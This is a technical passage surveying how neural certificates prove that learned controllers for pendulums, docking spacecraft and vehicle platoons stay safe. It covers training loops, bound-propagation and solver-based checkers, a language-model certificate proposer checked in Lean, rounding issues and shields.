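A state where V is positive adds nothing to the sum if V is falling, but adds 0.3 if V is rising at a rate of 0.3. Gradient descent then adjusts the weights of both V and the controller to lower the risk.

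A second program, the falsifier, searches the whole region for a state that violates the conditions. It may report a false violation, because it works with a small numerical tolerance, but it never misses a real one. A false alarm only adds an unnecessary training sample. If the falsifier finds no violation, the conditions hold throughout the region, except possibly in a tiny ball around the resting point, which the search excludes to avoid numerical problems.

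The guarantee still covers only starting states where V is below some level, provided that all states below that level lie inside the region. From other starts in the region, a trajectory could leave it while V is falling, and V may behave in any way outside.

Chang and colleagues tested the loop on a pendulum, a vehicle following a circular path, a hovering aircraft with six state variables and a two-link balancing robot. They report certified regions 300% to 600% larger than those of a standard linear controller. Training took between 13 and 180 times as long as checking. For the aircraft and the balancing robot, they relaxed the conditions slightly to avoid numerical problems in the solver, so those two proofs establish slightly less than the original conditions require.

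None of these controllers came from reinforcement learning. Each started as the standard linear controller, because training from random weights rarely led to a good one. Dai, Landry and colleagues (2021), in *Lyapunov-stable neural-network control*, kept the loop but used mixed-integer programming to find the counterexamples, and applied the method to a pendulum and to quadrotors in two and three dimensions. Abate (2025), in *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems*, describes how the work is divided in general. Training uses only samples of the system's behaviour, while checking uses the full model to extend the result to all states.

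### One round, starting from reinforcement learning

Žikelić and colleagues adapted the loop to random systems and to policies that begin with reinforcement learning. Their algorithm works as follows.

1. It trains the policy by proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning method. The reward is 1 in the target set, −1 in the unsafe set and 0 elsewhere.
2. It lays a grid over the state space and collects three training sets from the grid points: initial states, unsafe states and non-target states.
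3. It creates a second network, V, as a candidate reach-avoid supermartingale. The last layer of V can output only positive numbers, so V is never negative, whatever its weights. Each of the other three conditions becomes a loss.
4. It adjusts the weights of both networks to reduce the sum of the losses.
5. It checks the conditions over the whole state space. If they hold, the policy has its guarantee. Otherwise the algorithm adds the counterexamples to the matching training sets, makes the checking grid finer and returns to step 4.

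If time runs out first, the algorithm returns "unknown".

The three losses follow the wording of the conditions closely. For a required probability p they are

- initial loss: the largest value of max(0, V(x) − 1) over the initial points,
- safety loss: the largest value of max(0, 1/(1 − p) − V(x)) over the unsafe points, and
- decrease loss: the average of max(0, mean V at the next state − V(x) + margin) over the non-target points.

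With p = 0.9, for example, V has to be at least 10 on the unsafe set, so an unsafe point where V is 7 gives a safety loss of at least 3. The algorithm estimates the mean in the decrease loss from a sample of random disturbances. The checker tests the decrease condition at grid points, so the margin provides the slack needed to cover the states between them. Another loss penalises networks with large Lipschitz constants, because a flatter function needs less slack and allows a coarser grid.

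### Why zero training loss proves nothing

Suppose the one-number system runs the flawed policy from earlier, and the candidate is again V = |x| with ε = 0.02. A training set of 10,000 random states will usually miss the tiny flawed interval. The training loss is then zero, because V falls by at least 0.02 at every other non-target state. The policy is still unsafe, and training cannot correct the error because the training set contains no states from that interval.

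A loss can also fail to penalize violations at the states it samples. The zero function, for example, has a Lyapunov risk of zero because it is never negative and never rises. It is not a Lyapunov function, so the falsifier would reject it, but training on the counterexamples would not help because the risk is zero there too. Chang and colleagues offer an extra loss term to enlarge the certified region. This term favors higher values of V, so it also discourages the all-zero solution.

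Other methods build a margin into the loss. Mandal and colleagues trained their docking certificates to fall by 0.0001 per step, a thousand times the decrease the proof requires, and trained until the loss was exactly zero before every check. Even so, with starting positions up to 2 m from the chief along each axis, their five runs needed three to ten rounds of training and checking, so the checker rejected at least two zero-loss candidates in every run.

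In random systems, a valid certificate can also have a positive loss, because the decrease loss is computed from sampled disturbances and the sample may be unlucky. Žikelić and colleagues prove that the loss tends to zero as the number of samples grows, provided the candidate passes the check and its networks' outputs change slowly enough with their inputs. With any finite sample, only the check can establish whether a certificate is valid.

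### Fixing the policy or training it too

With the policy fixed, training can change only V, and no V can work for the flawed policy. The state 0.500005 is in both the flawed interval and the initial set, so V must be at most β there. The next state is unsafe, so V must be at least α there, and α is greater than β. V therefore cannot satisfy the decrease condition, and the loop would run until its time limit.

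If the policy can change as well, the counterexample shows how to repair it. The decrease loss at that state is

0.02 + |x + u| − |x|

which equals 3.02 when the action u is 3. It shrinks as u falls, and reaches zero at u = −0.02. To find this direction, gradient descent has to work out how a change in the action changes the next state, and how that changes V. Joint training therefore needs a model of the dynamics that a program can differentiate, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning only has to run a simulator.

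Because the network uses the same weights for every state, a repair at one state can cause violations elsewhere. The repair may also fix only the counterexample and leave neighbouring states unsafe, so Mandal and colleagues add several points from around each counterexample to the training data.

Joint training produces a new network whose performance engineers have to measure again, whereas a proof about a fixed policy applies to the network they have already tested. Zhou and colleagues limit the change by adding a loss term that penalizes any departure from the original policy's actions. In a simulated line of vehicles, their certified policies followed the desired speed about 12% less accurately than the original ones and had a slightly longer average time to collision.

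Žikelić and colleagues compared the two approaches on three tasks with random disturbances: a linear system with two state variables and limited actions, an inverted pendulum, and an agent that has to reach a target without hitting two obstacles. The policy and certificate each had two hidden layers of 128 neurons, and every run had a three-hour limit. In the first experiment, the policies had 100 iterations of PPO before joint training. In the second, they had only 20, and the team tried to certify them with the policy fixed and also with joint training. The table gives the highest probability of reaching the target safely that the method could certify.

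| Task | 100 iterations, joint training | 20 iterations, policy fixed | 20 iterations, joint training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear system | 93.3% | none | 96.7% |
| Inverted pendulum | 92.1% | none | none |
| Collision avoidance | 90.4% | none | 80.9% |

None of the three weak policies could be certified before joint training, which made two of them certifiable. It failed on the pendulum after seven rounds, and the team concludes that joint training needs a decent initial policy.

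The fixed-policy failures do not prove those policies unsafe, because a search can fail to find a certificate for a safe policy. The paper also does not report whether the policies trained for 100 iterations could have been certified unchanged. The experiment therefore shows that joint training can make a poorly trained policy certifiable, but not how often a well-trained one needs joint training. The linear system reached a higher certified probability from the weaker starting policy, which suggests that the figure depends partly on how the search happens to go. All these bounds are also low for dangerous machinery. A certified 90.4% allows for failure in almost one run in ten, although the true failure rate may be much lower.

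The first experiment also tested whether V has to take the unsafe set into account during training. The team trained V to prove arrival only, then calculated the probability of safety from V's lowest value on the unsafe set. This gave 83.4% on the linear system, 47.9% on the pendulum and no result on collision avoidance. At 47.9%, V was only about 1.9 times as high on the unsafe set as on the initial set, compared with about 12.7 times for the 92.1% certificate. Training V only to fall towards the target does not require it to be high in unsafe states.

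### The spacecraft docking study

Mandal and colleagues' docking problem has only four state variables, but it is a harder test because researchers had already proposed it as a challenge and existing methods could not prove its safety and arrival properties.

The team first trained networks of several sizes with PPO alone and ran each of them 4,000 times from rest.

| Hidden layers | Runs that stayed safe | Runs that docked | Average steps |
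|---|---|---|---|
| 2 layers of 4 | 100% | 10% | 1,821 |
| 2 layers of 8 | 11% | 100% | 389 |
| 2 layers of 16 | 30% | 100% | 50 |
| 2 layers of 32 | 5% | 100% | 59 |
| 2 layers of 64 | 100% | 100% | 55 |
| 4 layers of 64 | 100% | 99% | 58 |
| 2 layers of 200 | 92% | 100% | 51 |

All but the smallest network docked almost every time, but safety ranged from 5% to 100% with no steady trend across sizes. The table has only one result for each size, so the differences may be due to luck in training rather than size.

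For certification, the team chose a policy with two layers of 20 neurons and a certificate with two layers of 30, roughly the smallest networks for which the loop finished in a reasonable time. After ordinary training, policies of the nearest sizes in the table, 16 and 32, were safe in only 30% and 5% of runs, so the loop had to find safe policies at a size where reinforcement learning alone had mostly produced unsafe ones.

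They also changed the target from a circle 1 m across, used during the initial training, to a square with sides of 0.7 m for the certificates, because a square can be described with linear inequalities. The square fits inside the circle, so a deputy that reaches the square has also met the original goal.

The team made five attempts at each task, alternating between joint training and checking for up to 12 hours per attempt. Across five starting regions, which extended from 1 m to 5 m from the chief along each axis, a plain network for V produced only one verified certificate in 25 attempts, for the smallest region.

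### Fixing the certificate's value on known sets

Some of V's values can be fixed before training. V must be high on the unsafe set and can be as low as the designer likes on the target set, and simple inequalities describe both sets. Mandal and colleagues therefore put a filter in front of the network. The filter returns −10 for states in the target set and 1.2 for unsafe states, and the network supplies the value only for the remaining states.

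Since β is 1 and α is 1.00001, the unsafe set meets its condition automatically, and neither training nor checking has to deal with it. The fixed value on the target set helps with the decrease condition. Suppose V is 0.8 one step before the deputy docks. An untrained network might give the docked state a value of 1.5, so V would rise at docking and training would have to correct this. With the filter, V drops to −10, and every step into the target set from a state where V is at most 1 counts as a decrease.

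The checker then only has to verify that, from each safe, non-target state where V is at most β, the next state is not unsafe and either is in the target set or has a value at least ε lower. The filter makes V discontinuous at the edges of the two sets, but this is harmless because the proof that a deterministic reach-avoid certificate works does not require V to be continuous.

With filtering, all five attempts succeeded for starts within 2 m of the chief, taking just under two hours on average. Two of the five succeeded for starts within 3 m, and none succeeded for starts within 4 m or 5 m.

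### Chaining certificates

To cover more distant starts, Mandal and colleagues chained certificates together, so that the region one certificate covers becomes the target of the next. If a policy π₀ and a certificate V₀ already cover all starts within 3 m, then π₀ is certain to dock safely from any state where V₀ is at most β. A second policy, π₁, only has to bring the deputy safely from anywhere within 5 m into that region, where π₀ takes over.

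The target has to be this region, not just the starting positions of the previous stage, because the deputy is moving when it arrives and a guarantee for starts at rest would not be enough. The handover is safe because V₀ is at most β along every trajectory it covers, including at states where the deputy is moving.

While the system runs, a supervisor finds the smallest starting region that contains the deputy and uses the matching policy. When the deputy reaches that policy's target, the supervisor switches to the next policy inwards. Every stage ends after finitely many steps, so the whole sequence does too. The inner stages can also use a larger unsafe set than the real one. For instance, the 3 m stage treats everything beyond 4 m as unsafe, so its certificate doesn't have to deal with distant states.

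Five certificates in sequence covered starts up to 11 m from the chief along each axis:

| Starts covered | Fastest of five attempts | Total so far | Attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| within 3 m | 61 minutes | 1.0 hours | 2 of 5 |
| within 5 m | 48 minutes | 1.8 hours | 5 of 5 |
| within 7 m | 44 minutes | 2.5 hours | 5 of 5 |
| within 9 m | 63 minutes | 3.6 hours | 5 of 5 |
| within 11 m | 129 minutes | 5.7 hours | 5 of 5 |

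The final region has more than 13 times the area of the largest region that a single certificate covered. However, the total of 5.7 hours counts only the fastest attempt at each stage. With an average attempt at the last stage, the total would have been 7.7 hours, and with the slowest, 9.1. A single attempt at the first stage would probably have produced no certificate after 12 hours. A chain that begins at 2 m avoids this risk because every attempt at that stage succeeded. It reached 10 m in about five hours, again counting only the fastest of five attempts at each stage.

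More stages do not always save time. Three stages reached 7 m in 2.5 hours, while five smaller ones took 3.3 hours. The team has no general rule for choosing the intermediate regions and leaves this to future work.

With the chain, the proof covers a controller made of five networks and a supervisor that switches between them, not any one of the networks in the PPO table. This hardly matters to an engineer who only needs a safe docking controller, but it matters more to someone who already has a trained policy and wants to know whether it is safe.

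### Certificates for many connected machines

Chaining extends a certificate to more starting positions but does not reduce the number of state variables. A line of 50 vehicles with two state variables each has 100 in total. *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (2026), a survey, says that constructing one certificate for a large network is intractable. It recommends finding a certificate for each subsystem and combining these certificates, under conditions that limit how strongly the subsystems affect each other.

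Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Synthesis and Verification of String Stable Neural Certificates for Interconnected Systems*, use one such condition to prove string stability. In a string-stable line of vehicles, a disturbance does not grow as it passes from one vehicle to the next. Without this property, a small change of speed at the front can turn into a stop-and-go wave further back. Each vehicle i has its own function Vᵢ, which has to satisfy

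Vᵢ(next) ≤ sum over j of γᵢⱼ × Vⱼ(now) + ψ × |dᵢ|

The sum runs over the vehicle itself and its neighbours, dᵢ is the disturbance acting on the vehicle, and ψ is a constant. The weights γᵢⱼ measure how strongly vehicle j affects vehicle i, and they must sum to at most 1 − ε for each vehicle.

Let M be the largest of the functions at a given moment, and D the largest disturbance. Every term in the sum is at most its weight times M, so M at the next step is at most (1 − ε)M + ψD. Repeating this for t steps gives

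M(t) ≤ (1 − ε)ᵗ × M(0) + ψD/ε

With ε = 0.1, the effect of the starting state falls below 1% after 44 steps, and disturbances contribute at most 10ψD. The bound does not depend on the number of vehicles.

The condition for each vehicle involves only that vehicle and its neighbours, so the checker can treat vehicles separately. Vehicles with the same dynamics, the same policy and the same kind of neighbours can share a certificate, and checking one is enough for all of them. For a line of ten vehicles, training and checking took about 30 minutes without this shortcut and 18 with it. For 50 vehicles, the full method did not finish within four hours, while the shortcut again took about 18 minutes. The shortcut also handled 20 drones in formation and a power network with 50 inverters in roughly 20 minutes each.

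Simulations suggest that the extra training improved the behaviour as well. When the leading vehicle's speed varied slowly by 7 m/s, the disturbance under the original policy grew by a factor of up to 4.6 from one vehicle to the next. Under the certified policy, the largest factor was 0.993.

String stability does not by itself rule out collisions. Zhou and colleagues (2026) therefore give each vehicle a barrier function as well as a Lyapunov function, and allow its set of neighbours to change as the vehicles move. Training and checking took 37 minutes for three vehicles and two hours for six, and did not finish for 30. They then reused the three-vehicle policies and certificates for lines of 30 and 300 vehicles, with no additional training or checking time.

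The theorem behind this reuse does not quite support it. As stated, it requires every vehicle in the new system to match a different vehicle in the verified one, so the new system cannot be larger. For longer lines, the argument has to be that vehicles in the middle all face the same local conditions and can share one certificate. Whether this works depends on how the certificates combine. The 2026 paper requires that

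rate of change of Vᵢ ≤ sum over j of λᵢⱼ × Vⱼ

with coefficients λᵢⱼ that, taken together for the whole system, force all the functions towards zero. Suppose that each function falls at a rate equal to its own value, but rises at 0.6 times the value of each immediate neighbour's function. In a line of three vehicles, these rates still drive every function to zero. In a line of five, they allow all the functions to grow, although every vehicle satisfies the same kind of local condition as before.

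The difficulty disappears if each vehicle reacts only to vehicles ahead of it. It also disappears under a rule like the 2025 paper's, which limits the total influence on each vehicle separately, because lengthening the line does not change the total for a vehicle in the middle. The result for 300 vehicles may well be correct, but it needs one of these conditions. The team simulated its vehicles and robots, and lists communication delays, outside disturbances and real robots as future work.

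Other recent methods combine certificates without repeatedly training and checking neural networks. *From Data to Global Asymptotic Stability of Unknown Large-Scale Networks* (2025) builds Lyapunov functions for the subsystems from data, with a guarantee in a single step. The computation required grows in proportion to the number of subsystems, but grows much faster for a standard polynomial search over the whole network. *From Formal Methods to Data-Driven Safety Certificates of Unknown Large-Scale Networks* (2025) takes a similar approach to barrier functions.

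*Data-Driven Compositional Safety Verification of Interconnected Monotone Systems* (2026) uses neural certificates for monotone systems, in which raising the starting values never lowers any later value. The search for each local certificate can therefore focus on conditions at the boundary, and it needs only a finite amount of data instead of a model of each subsystem.

All these methods rely on the parts affecting each other only weakly or in an orderly way. Vehicles in a line often do, but the joints of a walking robot affect each other strongly, so its certificate may be harder to split. Splitting also doesn't shrink the networks. *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (2026) points out that most methods for neural barrier functions depend on solvers whose running time can grow exponentially with the size of the network, so even a certificate for one vehicle can take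 too long to check if its policy is a deep network.

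## Checking a certificate over every state

A computer can evaluate a certificate at only finitely many states, but the certificate's conditions have to hold at infinitely many. Each computation in a checker therefore covers a whole region of states, and finitely many regions cover all the states where the conditions must hold. A checker is sound if it never accepts a false certificate, though it may reject a true one.

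### From one state to a region

In the one-number system, the closed loop is x(t+1) = 0.8x(t), the target set is |x| ≤ 0.1 and the certificate is V = |x|. Suppose a checker has to prove that V falls by at least 0.01 at every state where |x| is between 0.1 and 1.

One method evaluates V on a grid and allows a margin for the states in between. The margin comes from Lipschitz constants, the limits on how fast a function's output can change. Here V has a Lipschitz constant of 1, and V at the next state has one of 0.8. If the grid points are 0.0125 apart, every state lies within 0.00625 of one. At a grid point c, V falls by 0.2|c|. At a nearby state, V can be lower by up to 0.00625, and its value one step later can be higher by up to 0.005, so V falls by at least

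0.2|c| − 0.01125

The grid points closest to the target are at ±0.10625, where this equals 0.01. So 144 evaluations, 72 on each side of zero, prove the claim for every state.

The margin also protects against flaws that lie between grid points. The flawed policy from earlier outputs +3 instead of about −0.1 in an interval 0.00001 wide. A continuous network that rose to +3 and came back down within that interval would have a Lipschitz constant of at least 620,000. The margin would then be nearly 4,000, and the check would fail at every grid point.

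Interval bound propagation needs no Lipschitz constant. It feeds a range of states through the formula instead of a single state. If x is between 0.5 and 0.6, V is between 0.5 and 0.6 now and between 0.4 and 0.48 at the next step, so V falls by at least 0.02. The ranges can be wider where V falls faster, and 28 ranges are enough for the whole proof.

This method treats the two values of V as independent, although both depend on the same x. For x from 0.1 to 1, it compares the lowest present value, 0.1, with the highest next value, 0.8, and can't rule out that V rises by 0.7. Linear bound propagation avoids this by bounding each quantity with linear functions of x instead of two fixed numbers. For positive x, V is x now and 0.8x at the next step, so it falls by 0.2x, which is at least 0.02 in this range. One computation for each side of zero completes the proof.

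In a neural network the lines are only approximate, because the function max(0, y) has a kink. If y ranges from a negative number l to a positive number u, then

αy ≤ max(0, y) ≤ u(y − l)/(u − l)

for any α between 0 and 1. Take |x| = max(0, x) + max(0, −x) with x between −1 and 1. Interval propagation bounds each term by 1 and the sum by 2. The upper lines are (x + 1)/2 and (1 − x)/2, which add up to exactly 1, the true maximum.

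Li and colleagues explain how α,β-CROWN, a widely used neural network verifier, applies this idea to an entire certificate condition, including the policy, the dynamics and the certificate. The program works backwards from the output to the state and replaces each non-linear operation with lines. One pass takes about as long as one gradient computation in training, and a theorem guarantees that the result is a true lower bound.

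### Splitting the regions that fail

Linear bounds over a large region are often too loose to show whether a condition holds there. Branch and bound therefore splits each undecided region in two and bounds each half separately, since lines fit a curve better over a shorter distance. α,β-CROWN first uses gradient descent to look for a counterexample, then bounds the whole region once, and splits it only if neither step gives an answer. It can split a region along its longest side, or along the variable for which slope times width is largest. A graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of regions at once. The verifier returns "verified", "falsified" or, if time runs out, "unknown".

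A certificate V usually has to decrease only where it is below some level ρ, and that region is rarely a box. The verifier accepts only boxes, so Li and colleagues use a box that contains the region. They check that at every state in the box, either V is at least ρ, or V decreases and the next state is still in the box.

As with Hamilton-Jacobi reachability grids, the computation required can grow exponentially with the number of state variables. A grid with 100 points per axis has 10,000 points in two dimensions and a trillion in six. Branch and bound reduces the computation by using larger regions where the condition holds by a wide margin, but it still needs small regions where the margin is narrow.

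In *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*, Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025) measured how much computation this check takes for systems in continuous time. The condition for these systems involves the barrier function's gradient, so they extended linear bounds to the gradient of the network. They replaced the dynamics with a linear approximation plus a bound on its error, and split the state space into triangles and their higher-dimensional equivalents.

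Four of the test systems had no control input. Three of these had two state variables, and the fourth, an aircraft avoiding an obstacle, had three. Checking the certificates took 1.7 to 145 seconds on a consumer graphics card. On the same networks, the solver dReal took 635 and 1,820 seconds for the two quickest cases and timed out on the others.

The other two systems had control inputs, and the network for each was a control barrier function, so the proof does not cover a particular policy. Checking the system with two state variables took 5.9 seconds and 4,608 regions. Checking a pole balanced on a cart, with four state variables and a network of similar size, took 36 minutes and three million regions. The two systems also differ in their dynamics, so the extra state variables may not explain the whole increase.

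Training can make a network easier to verify. α,β-CROWN computes its bounds with ordinary matrix operations, so gradient descent can improve the bounds themselves instead of only the values at sampled states. Li and colleagues report that, for a quadrotor moving in a vertical plane, training this way produced a model that was five times faster to verify than one trained on counterexamples.

### Why high probabilities are hard to certify

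For random systems, a checker also has to bound the average of V over the disturbances. Badings and colleagues divide the possible disturbances into cells, take an upper bound on V in each cell and weight it by the cell's probability. The result is never below the true average. They then require, at every grid point,

average V at the next state < lowest V in the cell − τK

where τ is the mesh size and K = L_V × L_f × (L_π + 1) combines the Lipschitz constants of the certificate, the dynamics and the policy. They prove that a certificate that passes this test at every grid point satisfies the original conditions everywhere.

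The margin τK becomes a problem when the required probability p is high. A reach-avoid supermartingale has to climb from 1 or below to at least 1/(1 − p) over the distance between the initial set and the unsafe set. Its Lipschitz constant is therefore at least

(1/(1 − p) − 1) / distance

As this number grows, the grid must be finer along every axis. Badings and colleagues avoid most of the increase by training a network to represent the logarithm of the certificate. This logarithm must be at most 0 on the initial set and at least log(1/(1 − p)) on the unsafe set. If the two sets are one unit apart, the smallest possible Lipschitz constants are as follows.

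| Required probability | Ordinary certificate | Logarithmic certificate |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9 | 2.3 |
| 99% | 99 | 4.6 |
| 99.99% | 9,999 | 9.2 |
| 99.9999% | 999,999 | 13.8 |

The decrease condition changes as well. For some ε > 0, it becomes

log E[exp(V(next state))] ≤ V(x) − ε

at every non-target state where V is below log(1/(1 − p)). If V satisfies all three conditions, exp(V) is an ordinary reach-avoid supermartingale, so the earlier proof still applies.

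The checker benefits only if it runs its test on the logarithmic scale. Suppose that p is 99.99%, K is 20, τ is 0.001 and the lowest value of V in a cell is 5, so that exp(V) is 148.4. A test on exp(V) would use a Lipschitz constant 10,000 times as large and subtract a margin of 200. The average at the next state would then have to be below −51.6, which is impossible because exp(V) is always positive. On the logarithmic scale, the margin is only 0.02, and the average of exp(V) has to be below exp(4.98), or 145.5. The test on exp(V) would need a grid more than 60 times finer along each axis to allow an average that high.

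The logarithm does not make every condition easier. Suppose V falls by 1 with probability 99% and rises by 5 otherwise. V then falls by 0.94 on average, but the logarithmic condition fails because the average of exp(V) rises by 85%. The condition gives rare large jumps heavy weight, which is appropriate when the goal is to show that failures are rare.

### Tighter Lipschitz constants

It is intractable to compute the exact Lipschitz constant of a large network, so checkers use upper bounds. The usual bound multiplies one number per layer, which can be wasteful. Take a network with two inputs and the output

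max(0, 4x₁ − x₂) + 2 × max(0, x₂ − x₁)

The absolute values of the weights leaving x₁ add up to 5, and the largest weight in the second layer is 2, so the bound is 5 × 2 = 10. But most of the influence of x₁ passes through the first neuron, whose weight in the second layer is only 1. When Badings and colleagues give each neuron its own weight, the bound falls to 4 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 6.

The method also uses the identity max(0, y) = y/2 + |y|/2. In the linear half, the paths from x₁ partly cancel, leaving 4 − 2 = 2. The average of 2 and 6 is 4, the exact Lipschitz constant for this small network. On the networks tested, the method took 0.2 seconds, while a specialised solver usually needed more than 100 seconds to find a better bound.

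Their checker also refines the grid only where a finer grid could change the result. If a grid point violates the original condition, the certificate is invalid however fine the grid, so the checker returns the point as a counterexample. If the point satisfies the condition but not by the required margin, the checker splits its cell.

The team compared the full method with its own version of the earlier method, which uses neither logarithms nor the tighter bounds. The policy and the certificate each had three hidden layers of 128 neurons, and the learner could adjust both. The table gives the highest probability at which at least eight of ten runs finished within 30 minutes, and the average time. The highest probability tested was 99.9999%.

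| Task | State variables | Earlier method | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear system | 2 | 99.9% in 699 s | 99.9999% in 42 s |
| Linear system, harder layout | 2 | none | 99.9999% in 175 s |
| Inverted pendulum | 2 | 80% in 721 s | 99.9999% in 137 s |
| Collision avoidance | 2 | 80% in 252 s | 99.9999% in 137 s |
| Triple integrator | 3 | none at 90% or above | 99.9999% in 454 s |
| Planar robot | 3 | none | 99.99% in 400 s |

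The logarithm accounts for most of the gain in probability. Using it alone certified 99.9999% on three of the four tasks with two state variables, while using the tighter bounds alone did so on none. These results largely resolve the earlier concern that certified probabilities near 90% are too low for dangerous machinery, but only for small systems. Certification of the planar robot failed at 99.9999%, and in a preliminary test with four state variables, only five of ten runs certified 99.99% within 90 minutes.

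The method also worked with initial policies from four other reinforcement learning algorithms, and usually certified 99.9999% in under ten minutes. But no single set of training settings worked for every task.

### Solvers that look for a counterexample

A satisfiability solver checks a condition by searching for a state that violates it. Its input is the condition's negation, such as "V is at most β, the state is outside the target, and V does not fall by ε". The condition holds everywhere if the solver proves that no state satisfies the negation, and any state it finds is a counterexample.

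For networks built from max(0, y) and linear dynamics, a solver can in principle accept every true certificate and reject every false one, but it may take a very long time. Each neuron is either on or off, and once that pattern is fixed, the whole network is linear and easy to check. The docking condition of Mandal and colleagues involves the policy's 40 neurons once and the certificate's 60 neurons twice, for the present and the next state, which makes 160 neurons and up to 2¹⁶⁰ patterns, or about 10⁴⁸. Solvers rule out most patterns in large groups, but the problem is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every case in time that grows only as a fixed power of the network's size.

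No algorithm can decide every formula that contains sines, exponentials and similar functions, so dReal checks such formulas with a tolerance δ. Its verdict that no counterexample exists is a proof. Its other verdict, "δ-sat", means only that a slightly loosened version of the formula has a solution.

dReal's tolerance matters for Lyapunov functions because they barely fall near the resting point. In the one-number system, V = |x| falls by 0.2|x| at every state except zero, so there is no counterexample. But with a tolerance of 0.001, dReal can treat any state within 0.005 of zero as a possible counterexample and return "δ-sat" for a valid certificate.

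### Certificates proposed by a language model

Cao and colleagues built LLM2Cert to settle such cases without loosening the conditions. Its certificates are formulas, not networks. It works as follows.

1. A language model, GPT-5.6 in the experiments, proposes a formula for the certificate. If the system has a control input, it also proposes a formula for the policy.
2. A program derives the conditions that the certificate has to meet and screens them on sampled states.
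3. If the candidate passes, each condition goes either to a group of solvers, which have 30 seconds, or to the proof checker Lean.
4. If the solvers leave a condition open, it goes to Lean too. The language model writes a proof, and Lean either accepts it or returns errors for the model to fix, for up to six rounds and 15 minutes.
5. If a condition fails or stays open, the model receives the evidence and proposes a new certificate. It has five attempts and 40 minutes per system.

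The language model that writes the proof does not have to be trustworthy, because it cannot change the statement to be proved and the program rejects proofs that contain placeholders or extra axioms.

One of the benchmark systems has two state variables and has to avoid a disc of radius 1 around the point (2, 2). It starts within 0.6 of the origin. The language model proposed a policy and, written with B negative on the safe side as before, the barrier function

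B = x₁² + x₂² − 1

Solvers confirmed within their time limit that the policy respects its action limits, that B is at most 0 on the initial set, and that B is positive on the unsafe disc. The last condition is that B falls wherever it is zero, which is everywhere on the unit circle. Its formula contains a cosine, and the only solver able to handle it over an unbounded region timed out.

Lean accepted the model's third attempt at a proof. On the circle, B falls at the rate

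2x₁²/(1 + x₁²) + 2x₂²/(1 + x₂²) − (1.4 − 0.2x₁²)x₁x₂ + 0.4(1 + cos x₁)x₂²

Neither x₁² nor x₂² exceeds 1 on the unit circle, so the first two terms add up to at least x₁² + x₂², which is 1. The product x₁x₂ is at most one half in absolute value, so the third term is at least −0.7. The last term is never negative because a cosine is never below −1. B therefore falls at a rate of at least 0.3 everywhere on the circle. This proof takes a few lines once someone has found the right inequalities, but the solver's search did not find them.

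To test the system, Cao and colleagues assembled a benchmark of 105 stability and safety problems. They started with 233 entries from earlier work and had 80 left after removing duplicates and near-duplicates. Only seven of those had five or more state variables. They then added 25 problems, which brought the number with five or more state variables to 25.

LLM2Cert verified 66 of the 80 problems from the literature and 15 of the 25 new ones, for a total of 81. It verified 57 with solvers alone and 60 with Lean alone. The team also ran five existing methods on the 51 problems that at least one of them supports. Together, these methods verified 19 under their own conditions, while LLM2Cert verified 40. The existing methods solved two problems that LLM2Cert did not.

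To separate checking from searching, the team then froze the 81 successful certificates and ran each type of checker on them.

| Checker | Certificates verified | Average time when successful |
|---|---|---|
| Solvers alone | 59 | 4 s |
| Lean alone | 64 | 579 s |
| Both, as in LLM2Cert | 81 | 119 s |

The 22 certificates that the solvers did not settle all involve non-polynomial functions. The solvers settled 58 certificates with 30 seconds per condition and only one more with 15 minutes. The comparison favours the combined system because it includes only certificates on which that system had already succeeded. It still shows that the two kinds of checker fail on different problems.

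Error messages also helped the language model repair proofs. Among 26 conditions whose first Lean proof had failed, it repaired one proof when told only that the proof was wrong, 17 when given Lean's raw error messages, and 21 when a program sorted the errors and looked up relevant theorems.

In LLM2Cert, a language model writes the policy as a short formula, along with its certificate. The method handles only deterministic systems and is not yet a tool for certifying policies trained by reinforcement learning. An engineer who is free to choose the controller may prefer such a formula because it is much easier to check than a neural network.

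### Approximate verdicts and rounding

An objection to computer-checked certificates is that the theorems concern exact numbers and exact conditions, while the software often uses neither. Cao and colleagues rechecked the 19 problems that existing methods had verified, and only 11 still had a certificate that passed the exact conditions. Four of the other certificates received the verdict "δ-sat", which leaves them undecided. Another four, from a method that relies on numerical optimisation of polynomials, failed. All four certificates from the linear bound method of Vertovec and colleagues passed.

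Part of the answer is to state exactly what the loosened check proves. An example by Li and colleagues allows a tolerance of 0.000001 in the decrease condition, so that

V(next) < 0.9 × V(now) + 0.000001

As long as the system stays in the region checked, this forces V down to about 0.00001. It does not prove that the system converges to the resting point, but for most machines getting this close is enough. A reach-avoid certificate avoids the problem because V does not have to decrease inside the target set. In the one-number system, V decreases by at least 0.02 everywhere outside that set, which is 20 times dReal's tolerance.

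Rounding affects every checker that uses ordinary computer arithmetic. In 32-bit arithmetic, neighbouring numbers just below 1 are about 0.00000006 apart. The docking certificates of Mandal and colleagues only have to fall by 0.0000001 per step, which is less than two such gaps, and evaluating a network involves many rounded sums and products. A checker using 32-bit numbers could therefore compute a fall in V when V actually rises. With 64-bit numbers the gaps are about 500 million times smaller, which leaves ample room for rounding error.

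A checker can also remain sound by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up, so that rounding errors can only make the check stricter. Another remedy is to require a decrease larger than the worst-case total rounding error. This margin is useful in any case because the deployed policy also computes with rounded numbers, so its actions differ slightly from those in the proof.

Lean removes rounding from the proof, but LLM2Cert uses it only for conditions that solvers can't settle. Solvers settled 253 of the 296 conditions in its 81 certificates, so most of the result still depends on the solvers' code being correct. For neural policies, a proof in Lean would also have to cover the network's arithmetic. Cao and colleagues point to recent work that has begun to do this by defining neural networks in Lean and checking bounds for learned controllers there.

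## Correcting unsafe actions while the policy runs

Most of the proofs so far concern one fixed policy, so retraining the network means repeating the check. A safety filter avoids this. It sits between the policy and the machine, passes safe actions through and replaces unsafe ones. A single proof about the filter then covers every policy placed in front of it, even an untrained network, but the filter has to run at every step while the machine operates.

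### Shields for finite models

If a system has finitely many states, a computer can work out the allowed actions in advance. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues call the result a shield and compute it by solving a game. In each round, the environment makes a move and the controller responds with an action. The controller loses if the system ever enters an unsafe state. The winning region is the set of states from which the controller can always avoid losing, and the shield allows an action only if the next state is certain to be in that region.

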